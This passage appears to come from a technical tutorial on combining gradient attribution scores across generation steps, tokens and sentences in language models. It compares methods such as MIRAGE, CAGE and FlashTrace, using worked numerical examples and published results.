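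Integrated Gradients is additive too, because averaging along a path preserves sums. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use the summed log-probability as their only target score, so they need one attribution run per text instead of one per token. This helped them build a benchmark with more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations of those answers, each up to 400 tokens long.

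### Norms and absolute values do not add up

Gradient saliency takes the norm of the gradient, and by the triangle inequality the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms:

‖Σ_t g_{t,i}‖ ≤ Σ_t ‖g_{t,i}‖

The two sides are equal only if all the nonzero gradients point in the same direction. B's gradients, (0, 2) and (0, 1), both point the same way, so both sides are 3. A's gradients point in largely opposite directions, so the norm of their sum is only 0.5, while A's saliencies add up to 1 + 1.12 = 2.12.

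The norm of the summed gradient measures how much one small nudge can raise the log-probability of the whole response. Moving A's embedding by 0.01 in the direction (0, 1) raises that log-probability by 0.005, the most any nudge of that length can. The sum of the saliencies adds up the largest increase possible at each step, even when the steps need different nudges. Moving A by 0.01 along (1, 0) raises the first target score by 0.01, and moving it the same distance along (−1, 0.5) raises the second by about 0.011, but no single nudge of that length can do both. The sum is therefore only an upper limit on how much one nudge can raise the log-probability of the whole response.

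Current software can produce either number, and the map could be labelled "L2 gradient saliency" in both cases. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool in which the user selects part of a response. The code adds up the losses (negative log-probabilities) of the selected tokens, runs one backward pass and takes the L2 norm at each earlier token, which would give A a score of 0.5. Inseq takes the norm at each step, so a user who adds up its rows before any rescaling would get 2.12.

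The same inequality applies to absolute values. The absolute Input×Gradient scores add up to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for A and 2 + 1 = 3 for B, so A ranks above B, although B's signed total is far larger in magnitude. The program has to take the absolute values before adding, so it needs a backward pass for every row.

### What each rule keeps and loses

| Rule | A | B | y_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of signed scores | +0.5 | −3 | +3 |
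| Sum of absolute scores | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest absolute score, with its sign | +2 | −2 | +3 |
| Sum of saliencies | 2.12 | 3 | 2.24 |
| Norm of the summed gradient | 0.5 | 3 | 2.24 |

The signed sum keeps the direction of the effect and the link to the response's log-probability, but it hides cancellation. A token with a score of 0.25 at both steps would have the same total as A, although it hardly mattered at either. The absolute sum shows that A was active, but not whether it helped or hurt. It also accumulates more noise, because random errors that would partly cancel in a signed sum mostly add up.

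Reporting both sums avoids having to choose. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, combine them into a ratio that they call direction consistency:

consistency = |Σ a| / Σ |a|

It is 1 when all the scores have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. Wang and colleagues apply it to the tokens within a passage, using Integrated Gradients, but it works equally well for one token's scores at different steps. In the running example it is 0.5/3.5 ≈ 0.14 for A and 1 for B. A's low value shows that its small total comes from two large opposing effects.

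Taking the mean instead of the sum does not change the ranking of the prompt tokens, because each of them has a score in every row. Generated tokens have scores in fewer rows. In a 200-token response, the first token has 199 scores and the second-to-last has one, so a sum gives early tokens more chances to build up a high total. Averaging over the available rows removes this advantage, but scores near the end then depend on very few steps. The mean also depends on how the software treats empty cells. For example, y_1 has a mean of 3 over its one available row, but 1.5 if the program counts the empty cell as zero.

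The maximum instead shows whether a token mattered strongly at any step. Suppose a name in the prompt scores 0.9 at the one step where the model copies it and 0 at the other 99, while a formatting instruction scores 0.02 at every step. The instruction has the higher mean (0.02 against 0.009), but the name has the higher maximum. The maximum is therefore useful for tracing one detail in a long response. However, one noisy score can decide the result, and a longer response is more likely to contain one. With signed scores, the plain maximum also picks the wrong entry for tokens like B, returning −1 instead of −2.

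### How the target score weights the steps

Adding up rows weights the steps equally only if their scores are on the same scale, and the scale depends on the target score. Suppose each step has two candidate tokens, and a prompt token has the same effect on their logit difference at every step. The prompt token's score is that effect multiplied by 1 − p if the target is the log-probability, or by p(1 − p) if the target is the probability, where p is the probability of the generated token.

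| p | Weight with log-probability | Weight with probability | Weight with logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1 |

With the log-probability, 61% of the input token's total comes from the least expected output token and less than 1% from the most expected. With the probability, 60% comes from the middle one. The analyst never chose these weights, and the finished map does not show them.

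Giving confident steps a low weight is often reasonable, for example when the model is only completing a word it has already begun. But if the model copies a date from the prompt with probability 0.99, that step adds almost nothing to the total, even though the date may be the part of the answer someone wants to trace.

Summing the tokens' probabilities also differs from explaining the probability of the whole response. That probability, P, is a product, and its gradient is

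∇P = P Σ_t ∇log p_t

The gradient baseline in *TracLLM* (2025), a framework for tracing outputs back to long prompts, differentiates the conditional probability P of the whole output. This gives the same map as differentiating the summed log-probability, apart from the overall scale, but the scale can cause numerical trouble. If 200 tokens have a probability of 0.8 each, P is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and gradients that small can round to zero in low-precision arithmetic. Differentiating the log-probability avoids this problem.

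An analyst can also choose the weights explicitly. The weighted sum Σ_t w_t a_{t,i} is the Input×Gradient score for the target Σ_t w_t F_t if the program treats the weights as constants. Inseq's *Data Classes* documentation describes a function that multiplies each step's scores by a quantity such as the token's probability. Because Inseq differentiates the probability by default, multiplying by it again would apply the factor p twice, and the weights in the example would become about 0.0098, 0.125 and 0.032.

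### Normalizing each row first

Another way to control the weights is to divide each row by its total absolute score before combining the rows:

ã_{t,i} = a_{t,i} / Σ_j |a_{t,j}|

Any factor shared by a whole row cancels, so the log-probability and the probability now give the same map. Inseq's default rescaling has this effect.

The absolute values in the denominator are essential for signed scores. In the running example, the first row, +2 and −2, sums to zero, so it can't be divided by its signed sum. The second row sums to 0.5, and dividing by that would turn −1.5, −1 and +3 into −3, −2 and +6.

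A drawback of normalization is that it gives every step the same total, whether or not the input mattered there. If the prediction of a comma hardly depends on any particular token, its row may be mostly noise, and normalizing gives that noise as much weight as the scores for a decisive word.

The result also depends on when the program removes the generated prefix:

| Order of operations | Row 1: A, B | Row 2: A, B | Total: A, B |
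|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize, then remove y_1 | +0.50, −0.50 | −0.27, −0.18 | +0.23, −0.68 |
| Remove y_1, then normalize | +0.50, −0.50 | −0.60, −0.40 | −0.10, −0.90 |

A's total changes sign even though the underlying table is the same. In a long response, the prefix grows at every step and tends to take a larger share of the row, so normalizing before removing the prefix tends to give later steps less weight in the map of the prompt.

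### From tokens to words and sentences

A map of a long prompt usually needs columns combined as well, since few people want a separate score for each piece of a word. For Input×Gradient, the signed sum over a sentence S, Σ_{i∈S} e_i · g_i, estimates how much the target score would drop if every embedding in S were zeroed, using the same linear approximation as before. Summing over steps first or tokens first gives the same result.

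By default, Inseq instead merges neighbouring tokens by keeping the score with the largest absolute value, along with its sign. Its documentation gives the example of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1, which become −0.7, whereas the signed sum is −0.3. The same default applies when a user merges several generated tokens into one span. Inseq also offers the sum, mean, maximum, minimum, product and vector norm. For the probabilities of merged output tokens, the default is the product, which gives the probability of the whole span.

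The order of the steps matters for rules other than the signed sum. Sarti and colleagues describe merging the pieces of a word first and reducing the embedding entries second. Suppose two pieces have the entry-by-entry products (3, 0) and (0, 4). Merging first, by keeping the largest absolute value of each entry, gives (3, 4), whose L2 norm is 5. Taking the norms first gives 3 and 4, the larger of which is 4.

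Sums of norms or absolute values favour long passages. The gradient baseline in *TracLLM* takes the L1 norm at each token and adds up the norms within each text. A 500-token text with a saliency of 0.01 per token would score 5, while a 50-token text with one token at 2 and the rest at 0.01 would score 2.49. *TracLLM* attributes the baseline's weak results to noisy gradients, and adding up norms over long texts may well make that problem worse.

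Tenney and colleagues also sum saliencies over words, sentences or paragraphs. They acknowledge that this may make long segments look more important than they are, but it wasn't a serious problem in their own informal use. They illustrate the tool with a prompt for recommending dishes, which led the model to suggest quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. The sentence-level map highlighted the analysis of an onion soup in one of the prompt's worked examples, where the next line recommended the soup even though the customer disliked onions. The map led a developer to a real mistake in the prompt, but this illustration doesn't measure how often the tool works.

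Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of length but can dilute one decisive word. For a map between sentences, the average can cover a whole block of the table, with the output sentence's tokens as rows and the input sentence's tokens as columns, so the dilution happens in both directions. Wang and colleagues compromise by dividing the sum of absolute scores by the square root of the number of tokens, N:

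strength = Σ |a| / √N

Three invented sentences show how the rules differ:

| Rule | 20 tokens: one at 1, the rest at 0 | 3 tokens at 0.1 each | 60 tokens at 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Sum divided by √N | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The sum ranks the long, weak sentence first, and the mean ranks the short one first. Dividing the sum by √N ranks the sentence with the decisive word first here, but length still matters. If every token has the same score, a passage four times as long gets twice the strength.

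Wang and colleagues used this measure on the long reasoning that models write before an answer. About 30% to 40% of the segments held 80% of the total strength. They kept negative scores because a wrong attempt can lower the probability of the correct answer and still be necessary to the reasoning. They then trained models only on segments with high strength and a consistency of at most 0.8. Compared with training on the full text, this raised accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened the output by up to 18%. The selected segments were longer than average, making up about 33% of the segments but 45% of the tokens. They attribute this difference to many of the unselected segments being repetitions or broken-off thoughts, but the formula's remaining length bias could also contribute.

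### Selecting the steps first: MIRAGE

A fluent answer contains many tokens that the model could predict from grammar or general knowledge, and their rows reveal little about its sources. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, leave most of these rows out. Their method, MIRAGE, adapts the PECoRe procedure to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and adds them to the prompt. It works as follows:

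1. At each step, run the model with and without the documents, keeping the question and the generated prefix the same, and measure the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions.
2. Keep the steps where the divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average.
3. At each of these steps, find the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. Differentiate the probability of the actual token minus the probability of that alternative, and take the L2 norm of the gradient at every document token.
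4. Keep the highest-scored document tokens, either the top three or the top 5%, and cite the documents that contain them.

A sentence's citations are all the documents cited at any of its selected steps. If five tokens have divergences of 0.1, 0.1, 2, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.75. The threshold is about 1.25, so only the third token is selected.

MIRAGE never adds up scores from different steps, so they can't cancel out, and a step where the model is confident can count fully once it passes the threshold. However, this means MIRAGE doesn't distinguish a document cited once from one that influenced every selected token. The threshold is relative to the answer, so it will usually select a few tokens even if the documents had very little effect overall. If the documents only make the model more confident in a token it already preferred, the actual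 token and the alternative are the same, so the difference in step 3 is zero and there is no gradient to rank the document tokens by.

Selecting steps saves time because MIRAGE needs two forward passes, plus one backward pass for each selected token. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured, a 200-token response with 20 selected tokens would take about 0.7 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for the full table.

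Qi and colleagues first compared the citations with human judgements about short answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. They used 1,144 test examples for which the model gave exactly the answer the annotators had judged. MIRAGE's citations matched the annotators' judgements 83.4% of the time when it used the top 5% of tokens, and 86.7% of the time with a threshold tuned on 142 annotated examples. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched them 68.0% of the time, or 84.2% after machine translation into English.

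They then compared MIRAGE with self-citation on longer answers to questions from a Reddit forum. In self-citation, the model is prompted to cite its own sources. The same 11-billion-parameter model judged the citations.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, MIRAGE (top 5%) | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
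| Llama 2 7B, MIRAGE (top 5%) | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Precision is the share of citations that are correct, recall measures how much of the answer is supported by its citations, and F1 combines the two. MIRAGE was clearly better for Zephyr. For Llama 2, its citations supported more of the answer, but more of them were wrong.

Both experiments measure whether a document supports the answer, not whether it influenced the model. In one of the paper's examples, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms and cited a document that describes using the code to stop an alarm. MIRAGE cited nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document does not support the sentence. But the model may well have based the claim on a misreading of that document, in which case a faithful attribution would have cited it.

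*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) still lists MIRAGE among current methods, alongside methods that remove parts of the prompt. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare MIRAGE with their own removal method, ARC-JSD. It removes one sentence at a time, measures how far the next-token distribution moves at each step of the original response, and adds up the distances, which can't cancel because they are never negative. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts from about 94 sentences of context, ARC-JSD's top-ranked sentence matched the human-labelled evidence more often than the baselines' did, by about 10.7% on average.

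That comparison does not measure gradient quality alone, because the merging rule may account for part of the gap. MIRAGE was designed to cite documents, but Li and colleagues combined its token scores into sentence scores to find a single top sentence.

Li and colleagues estimate that MIRAGE needs slightly more than four times as much computation as ARC-JSD, but this comparison also depends on an assumption. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, their formula matches Qi and colleagues' formula only when MIRAGE selects twice as many answer tokens as there are context sentences. With 94 sentences and five selected tokens, MIRAGE would need the equivalent of about 12 forward passes, while ARC-JSD would need about 94.

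### What to report with a map

Published descriptions often leave out the rule for combining steps. Huang and Chan name their models, software and number of integration steps, but in their implementation notes they say only that the scores "were aggregated to obtain the final heatmap". That could mean aggregation over embedding entries, generation steps or both.

Researchers should also report which tokens they leave out. Admoni and colleagues exclude punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. This could change a map a great deal in a case like Nguyen's, where chat-template tokens held 36% of the score. Researchers who compare two maps also need to name the similarity measure. Admoni and colleagues compared maps for a model's answers with maps for its explanations of those answers. On one set of questions, the Integrated Gradients maps for Llama 3.1 8B had an average rank correlation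 of 0.42 but a cosine similarity of only 0.017. Cosine similarity depends on the relative sizes of the scores, so a few very large ones can dominate it.

A complete description of a prompt map could look like this:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Response | Written by the model, which took the most probable token each time; full text supplied |
| Target score | Sum of the log-probabilities of all response tokens, including the end-of-sequence token |
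| Step weights | None beyond those that the log-probability implies |
| Token score | Dot product of embedding and gradient, with a zero reference |
| Tokens left out | Generated prefix and chat-template tokens |
| Row normalization | None |
| Rule for combining steps | Signed sum |
| Rule for merging tokens | Signed sum within each sentence |
| Software | Name, version and any changed defaults |

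Researchers should report the sign convention with the target score, because differentiating the loss instead of the log-probability reverses the sign of every Input×Gradient score. If they normalize rows, they should also report whether they did so before or after removing the prefix. Publishing the unnormalized attribution table as well would take little space and let others apply a different normalization rule.

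## Influence that passes through generated tokens

Adding up the prompt columns counts only each prompt token's direct effect on the steps being explained. A prompt token can also affect a step indirectly, by leading the model to write something that the step relies on. For example, one prompt in MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, names Martha Coolidge as the director of the film *The Prince and Me* and asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of the director's first name. A model that reasons in writing will probably write "Martha" before it counts the letters, so it can take the name from its own text when it writes "4". The row for "4" may therefore give the prompt's "Martha" a low score, even though the model originally got the name from the prompt.

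A single row measures direct influence, the effect of a token on a prediction when the text in between stays the same. A prompt token can also influence the prediction indirectly, by changing the words the model writes in between. Gradients miss this indirect influence because they leave out the model's choice of words.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on one retrieval problem with Qwen 3 8B. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%, while the share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. A single problem is very little evidence, but the direction is what one would expect when each new word builds on the last few.

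The simplest remedy is to explain the reasoning and the answer together, as Liang and colleagues do in DeltaTrace. In the running example, this gives the earlier totals of +0.5 for A and −3 for B. The sum includes A's effect on y_1, but it weights every reasoning token equally, whether or not it affected the answer, so two pages on an abandoned approach would count for more than the one line that determined the answer.

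### Following every path

Walker and Ewetz propose a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which weights earlier rows by how much the answer depends on them. It uses the whole attribution table, including the columns for generated tokens, and treats the table as a graph. Each token is a node, and each score is a link from an earlier token to a later one. The calculation has three steps:

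1. Replace every negative score with zero.
2. Divide each row by its total, so that its scores sum to one.
3. Multiply the scores along every path from a prompt token to the token being explained, and add up the products.

If a_{t,i} is the original score in row t and column i, the first two steps give

W_{t,i} = max(a_{t,i}, 0) / Σ_j max(a_{t,j}, 0)

We can picture the third step as a random walk. The walk starts at the answer token and repeatedly jumps to an earlier token, with a probability equal to its score, until it reaches the prompt. A prompt token's CAGE score is the probability that the walk ends there, so the prompt scores sum to one.

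To write this as a formula, make W square by adding a row of zeros for each prompt token. W then holds the scores for direct links, W² the totals for paths with one token in between, W³ the totals for paths with two, and so on. The series ends because links only run forwards in time, so no path has more links than there are generated tokens. Its sum is

Y = W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. (Walker and Ewetz call the matrix A, which here is the name of a token.)

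They also give a stepwise version for the row of one token τ:

Y_τ = W_τ + Σ_i W_{τ,i} W_i

Taken literally, this is only W + W², so it omits every path with two or more tokens in between. Suppose y_1 gets all its score from A, y_2 from y_1, and a third output token, y_3, from y_2. The only path from A to y_3 passes through two tokens, so the stepwise formula gives A a score of 0 for y_3, while the closed form gives it 1.

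The closed form and the sum agree if the coefficients change as the sum runs. The corrected loop starts with the row for y_3 and works backwards from the latest earlier token. At each generated token i, it adds W_i multiplied by the total that token i has accumulated so far, instead of by its original score W_{τ,i}. For y_3, the starting row gives y_2 a total of 1, adding the row for y_2 gives y_1 a total of 1, and adding the row for y_1 gives A a total of 1. An implementation of CAGE based on the paper should use the closed form or this corrected loop.

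Once the table exists, the remaining arithmetic takes little compute. To explain several output tokens, CAGE adds up their rows of Y, so each token counts equally. If the response is a single token, no other generated tokens come between it and the prompt, and the result is an ordinary attribution row with its negative scores removed.

### The path calculation in the running example

For y_1, the Input×Gradient scores were +2 for A and −2 for B. For y_2, they were −1.5 for A, −1 for B and +3 for y_1. CAGE removes the negative scores and rescales the rows, which leaves y_1 depending entirely on A and y_2 depending entirely on y_1. The only remaining path runs from A through y_1 to y_2, so A gets a score of 1 and B gets 0.

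Other ways of handling the signs give quite different results for y_2:

| Scores in the table | Direct: A, B | Through y_1: A, B | Total: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Input×Gradient (CAGE) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Absolute Input×Gradient | 0.27, 0.18 | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Signed Input×Gradient | −0.27, −0.18 | +0.27, −0.27 | 0, −0.45 |
| L2 saliency | 0.26, 0.23 | 0.17, 0.34 | 0.43, 0.57 |

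The signed version divides each row by the sum of its absolute values. With absolute values, for example, the row for y_2 becomes about 0.27 for A (1.5/5.5), 0.18 for B (1/5.5) and 0.55 for y_1 (3/5.5). The 0.55 for y_1 is then split equally between A and B.

CAGE attributes y_2 entirely to A, although A's direct effect on y_2 is negative. B had a negative effect on both output tokens, but its score is 0, the same as for a token with no influence. Using absolute values gives B a nonzero score but loses the sign of its effect. In the signed version, A's direct and indirect effects cancel exactly. Saliency ranks B first.

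### How CAGE performs

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with plain summation of the prompt columns on four models: Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). To save time, they worked with sentences instead of tokens. For the gradient methods, they averaged the token scores over each pair of sentences. They used five methods to produce the base scores that fill the table. One was Integrated Gradients, with 20 points on a path from the end-of-sequence embedding, and another multiplied Integrated Gradients scores by attention weights. The other three replaced sentences and reran the model.

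The first test used arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. Attribution coverage is the share of real sentences that get between half and one and a half times an equal share of the score. With three real sentences, each has to get between a sixth and a half. The figures before and after the arrows are for plain summation and CAGE:

| Base score | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
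|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.518 → 0.621 | 0.148 → 0.153 | 0.353 → 0.378 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| Context length probing | 0.411 → 0.483 | 0.441 → 0.502 | 0.368 → 0.456 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 → 0.437 | 0.309 → 0.472 | 0.196 → 0.458 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

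CAGE did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The three losses were small and all involved Integrated Gradients. The gradient-based scores improved somewhat on the two smaller models but barely improved on the two larger ones. The measure is higher when scores are spread evenly over the real sentences, though the model may not have used them evenly. Following many paths tends to even scores out, so some of the gain could come from that.

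The deletion tests are more favourable to CAGE. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences in order of score and measured RISE and MAS on the word problems, on MorehopQA and on a task where the model lists facts from its prompt. CAGE beat plain summation in all 120 comparisons they report, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the table. With Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B, CAGE reduced RISE (lower is better) from 0.474 to 0.412 on MorehopQA but only from 0.299 to 0.290 on the listing task.

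These gains are often smaller than the differences between base scores. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, context length probing with plain summation did better on RISE than Integrated Gradients with CAGE. An analyst with a weak base score may therefore gain more by switching to a better one than by tracing influence through generated tokens.

Walker and Ewetz did not test plain saliency or Input×Gradient as base scores. The most similar method they tested was Integrated Gradients, which CAGE consistently improved in the deletion tests, so a gain for Input×Gradient is plausible. But Input×Gradient takes the gradient at a single point and usually uses a zero reference, so its table of scores could contain larger errors, and CAGE multiplies those scores, including their errors.

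### No negative influence

Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative scores can carry real information, but they remove these scores because each one flips the sign of every path that passes through it, which can make positive and negative paths cancel. The products can also grow very large without row normalization. In one of their examples, this made a sentence outside the explained output the only one that appeared important.

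The CAGE paper's ablation supports these rules less clearly than the paper suggests. It compared full CAGE with a version that skipped the normalization and one that used the raw signed table, on 100 MorehopQA examples with Qwen 3 8B. With sentence replacement as the base score, RISE was 0.186, 0.212 and 0.214, a clear advantage for the full method. With attention times Integrated Gradients, it was 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, so the rules made little difference. The ablation did not test a signed table with normalized rows, like the signed version in the running example.

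The target score also affects how much CAGE discards. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measures how a hint in the prompt affects a model's answer directly and through the reasoning it writes. That reasoning could make the other options less likely as well as making the hinted one more likely. If the target score is the answer's log-probability, a token that lowers a rival's logit gets a positive contribution, which CAGE can keep, but if the target is the answer's own logit, the table omits that effect before CAGE is applied.

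It is possible to keep the signs by not following paths at all. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the prompt and the reasoning into units such as sentences. Their method, AttriCoT, removes each unit in turn and measures the change in the log-probability of every later unit. It then fits a linear equation for each output unit t:

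log p(y_t) ≈ γ_t + Σ_s α_{s,t} [x_s present] + Σ_τ β_{τ,t} [y_τ present]

Each bracket is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if it is not. The coefficients α and β are the scores of prompt units and earlier output units, and they can be negative. Removing each unit once is enough to score all the later units, so the number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of units. In deletion tests with four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT did better in almost every case than alternatives that use similar amounts of compute.

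### Multiplying along a path

AttriCoT's equations also show that the idea of a path is incomplete. Each equation takes the presence of some text as input and gives a log-probability as output, so chaining two of them would require a rule for how a lower log-probability changes the text the model writes. CAGE avoids this problem by treating scores as shares and multiplying them.

The multiplication leaves out which token the model would generate in place of y_1 if an input changed, and the attribution table doesn't contain this information. In the running example, zeroing A's embedding has no indirect effect on y_2 if the model still generates y_1. If it generates a different token, the effect depends on that token's embedding. The gradient at y_1's position in step 2 is (2, 1), so y_1's embedding (1, 1) has a score of 3. A replacement with the embedding (0, 1) would score 1, so the target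 score for y_2 should fall by about 2. A replacement with the embedding (2, 0) would score 4, so the target score should rise by about 1.

Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation. A CAGE score of 0.55 for a token therefore does not predict what would happen if someone removed that token. Measuring that requires changing the prompt and letting the model write its reasoning again, usually many times. Wei and colleagues distinguish such effects on the distribution of possible responses from what they call local causality, the dependencies within one fixed response.

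Row normalization adds the assumption that everything in the output comes from the prompt. If a model writes an invented date from memory, CAGE still divides all the credit for that date among the prompt tokens. Someone investigating a false statement therefore cannot tell from the map when nothing in the prompt was responsible.

Passing influence through generated tokens also makes the maps of later tokens more alike. If 90% of the weight in a token's row is on earlier output, then 90% of its CAGE map is a weighted average of those earlier tokens' maps. A noisy row near the start can affect every map after it. The averaging may also hide renewed reliance on the prompt late in a response. Wei and colleagues found that prompt units mattered most, relative to earlier output, at the start of a response. Their relative importance then fell, and usually rose again somewhere between the middle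 and about four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models were checking their answers against the question, but have not yet confirmed this.

*RIFT* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution about graphs of this kind. Attention flow, an older method that traces paths through a model's attention weights, ranked tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts for Qwen3 models. Its ranking evidently depended on the shape of the graph and hardly at all on the particular text. CAGE is less prone to this problem because it has no links between prompt tokens, but early output tokens still have more onward paths than late ones, whatever they contain.

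### Counting hidden-state routes twice

In the earlier formula F_3 = 2a + 3h + y_2, with h = y_1 + 0.5a, a affects the target score partly through h, the hidden state at y_1. If a, y_1 and y_2 all equal 1, the target score is 7.5, and the Input×Gradient scores are 3.5 for a (1.5 of it through the hidden state), 3 for y_1 and 1 for y_2.

Suppose the base method removes y_1 and its position. The target score then falls by all of 3h, which is 4.5, so y_1's score includes the 1.5 that came from a. Removing a lowers the target score by 3.5, which includes the same 1.5. If CAGE passes part of y_1's 4.5 back to a, some of that 1.5 is counted twice. Replacing the token instead of removing it, as Walker and Ewetz do with whole sentences, avoids this double counting only to the extent that the position still receives the same information from the prompt.

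Input×Gradient does not have this overlap in the linear example, since y_1's score of 3 concerns only its own embedding. When CAGE passes that 3 back to a, it adds a's possible effect on the choice of y_1, which the gradient left out. The remaining objection is that multiplication is a crude estimate of that effect. In a real network, the two routes also interact, so the scores separate less neatly.

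### Scoring a whole span at once: FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues address the cost of following paths with a method called FlashTrace. It doesn't use gradients. Instead, it builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), which goes through the model layer by layer and measures how much each position contributes to the vector at another position. If z is the contribution and y is the resulting vector, the score is the amount by which removing z would shrink y in the L1 norm:

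proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

For y = (3, 1) and z = (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. For z = (−1, 0), removing the contribution would make the vector longer, so the score is 0. Like CAGE, this scoring rule drops contributions that work against the result.

IFR has to repeat the calculation for each target token, but FlashTrace first adds up the vectors of all the tokens in the target span. The saving comes from the structure of attention. An attention head sends the same vector v_j from position j to every later position i and only changes its weight α_{i,j}, so

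Σ_i α_{i,j} v_j = v_j Σ_i α_{i,j}

The program adds up the weights, which are single numbers, and handles each long vector once. Target vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel before the program measures anything, but Pan and colleagues did not see this harm their results.

To follow indirect influence, FlashTrace repeats the calculation in hops. It first explains the answer, which gives every prompt and reasoning token a score. It then explains the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by the score it has just received. If ρ_k is the share of score on the reasoning at hop k and w⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the prompt scores from that hop, the final scores are

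w = w⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀w⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁w⁽²⁾ + …

Suppose the first pass assigns 10% of the score to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the next assigns 30% to the prompt and 70% to the reasoning. The prompt's total is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. CAGE would trace the remaining 0.63 all the way back to the prompt, but Pan and colleagues stop after one recursive hop in their main experiments.

For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR took over 38 minutes. Integrated Gradients ran out of memory on most of the long texts, so Pan and colleagues did not compare its faithfulness. They also did not include saliency or Input×Gradient among their baselines.

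Its accuracy depends on the measure. Recovery is the share of relevant prompt tokens that rank in the top tenth. The variable-tracking tasks hide chains of assignments, such as X2 = X1, in unrelated text.

| Task and measure | IFR | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking, three short chains: recovery | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| Variable tracking, one chain of ten: recovery | 0.155 | 0.514 |
| Variable tracking, one chain of ten: RISE | 0.153 | 0.143 |
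| MorehopQA: RISE | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Competition mathematics: RISE | 0.354 | 0.348 |

FlashTrace found far more of the relevant assignments, but its advantage in the deletion tests was modest.

It is also unclear how much the recursion contributed. Pan and colleagues write that a single hop significantly improves faithfulness, but their figures for MorehopQA don't support this. RISE was 0.127 with no recursion and 0.128, 0.130 and 0.133 with one, two and three hops. MAS was 0.209 with no recursion and 0.205 with one hop. The test should have favoured recursion, because it scored the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. Most of the improvement over IFR on this dataset therefore seems to come from scoring the span as a whole. Recursion may matter more in variable tracking, where the answer depends on a long chain, but Pan and colleagues do not report that comparison.

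Other work gives stronger evidence for following paths. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence*, an image patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by its strongest single path and 2nd when all paths were added up. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace claims back through the turns of a conversation, which raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Neither paper uses saliency or Input×Gradient scores.

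### Gradient influence between reasoning steps

The most direct evidence on plain gradients comes from a study of mathematical reasoning published in April 2026. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, wanted to find the steps that a model needs to reach its answer. They split each piece of reasoning into steps, roughly one per sentence, and defined the influence of step s_i on a later step s_j as

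I(s_i, s_j) = ‖∂(Σ_{t∈s_j} p_t) / ∂E_i‖

Here p_t is the probability of token t, E_i holds all the embeddings of step s_i, and the norm is the L2 norm. This is gradient saliency for whole steps, with the gradients summed before the norm is taken. It takes one backward pass per step, regardless of how many tokens the step contains. Because the target is a sum of probabilities, tokens with probabilities near 1 again contribute little.

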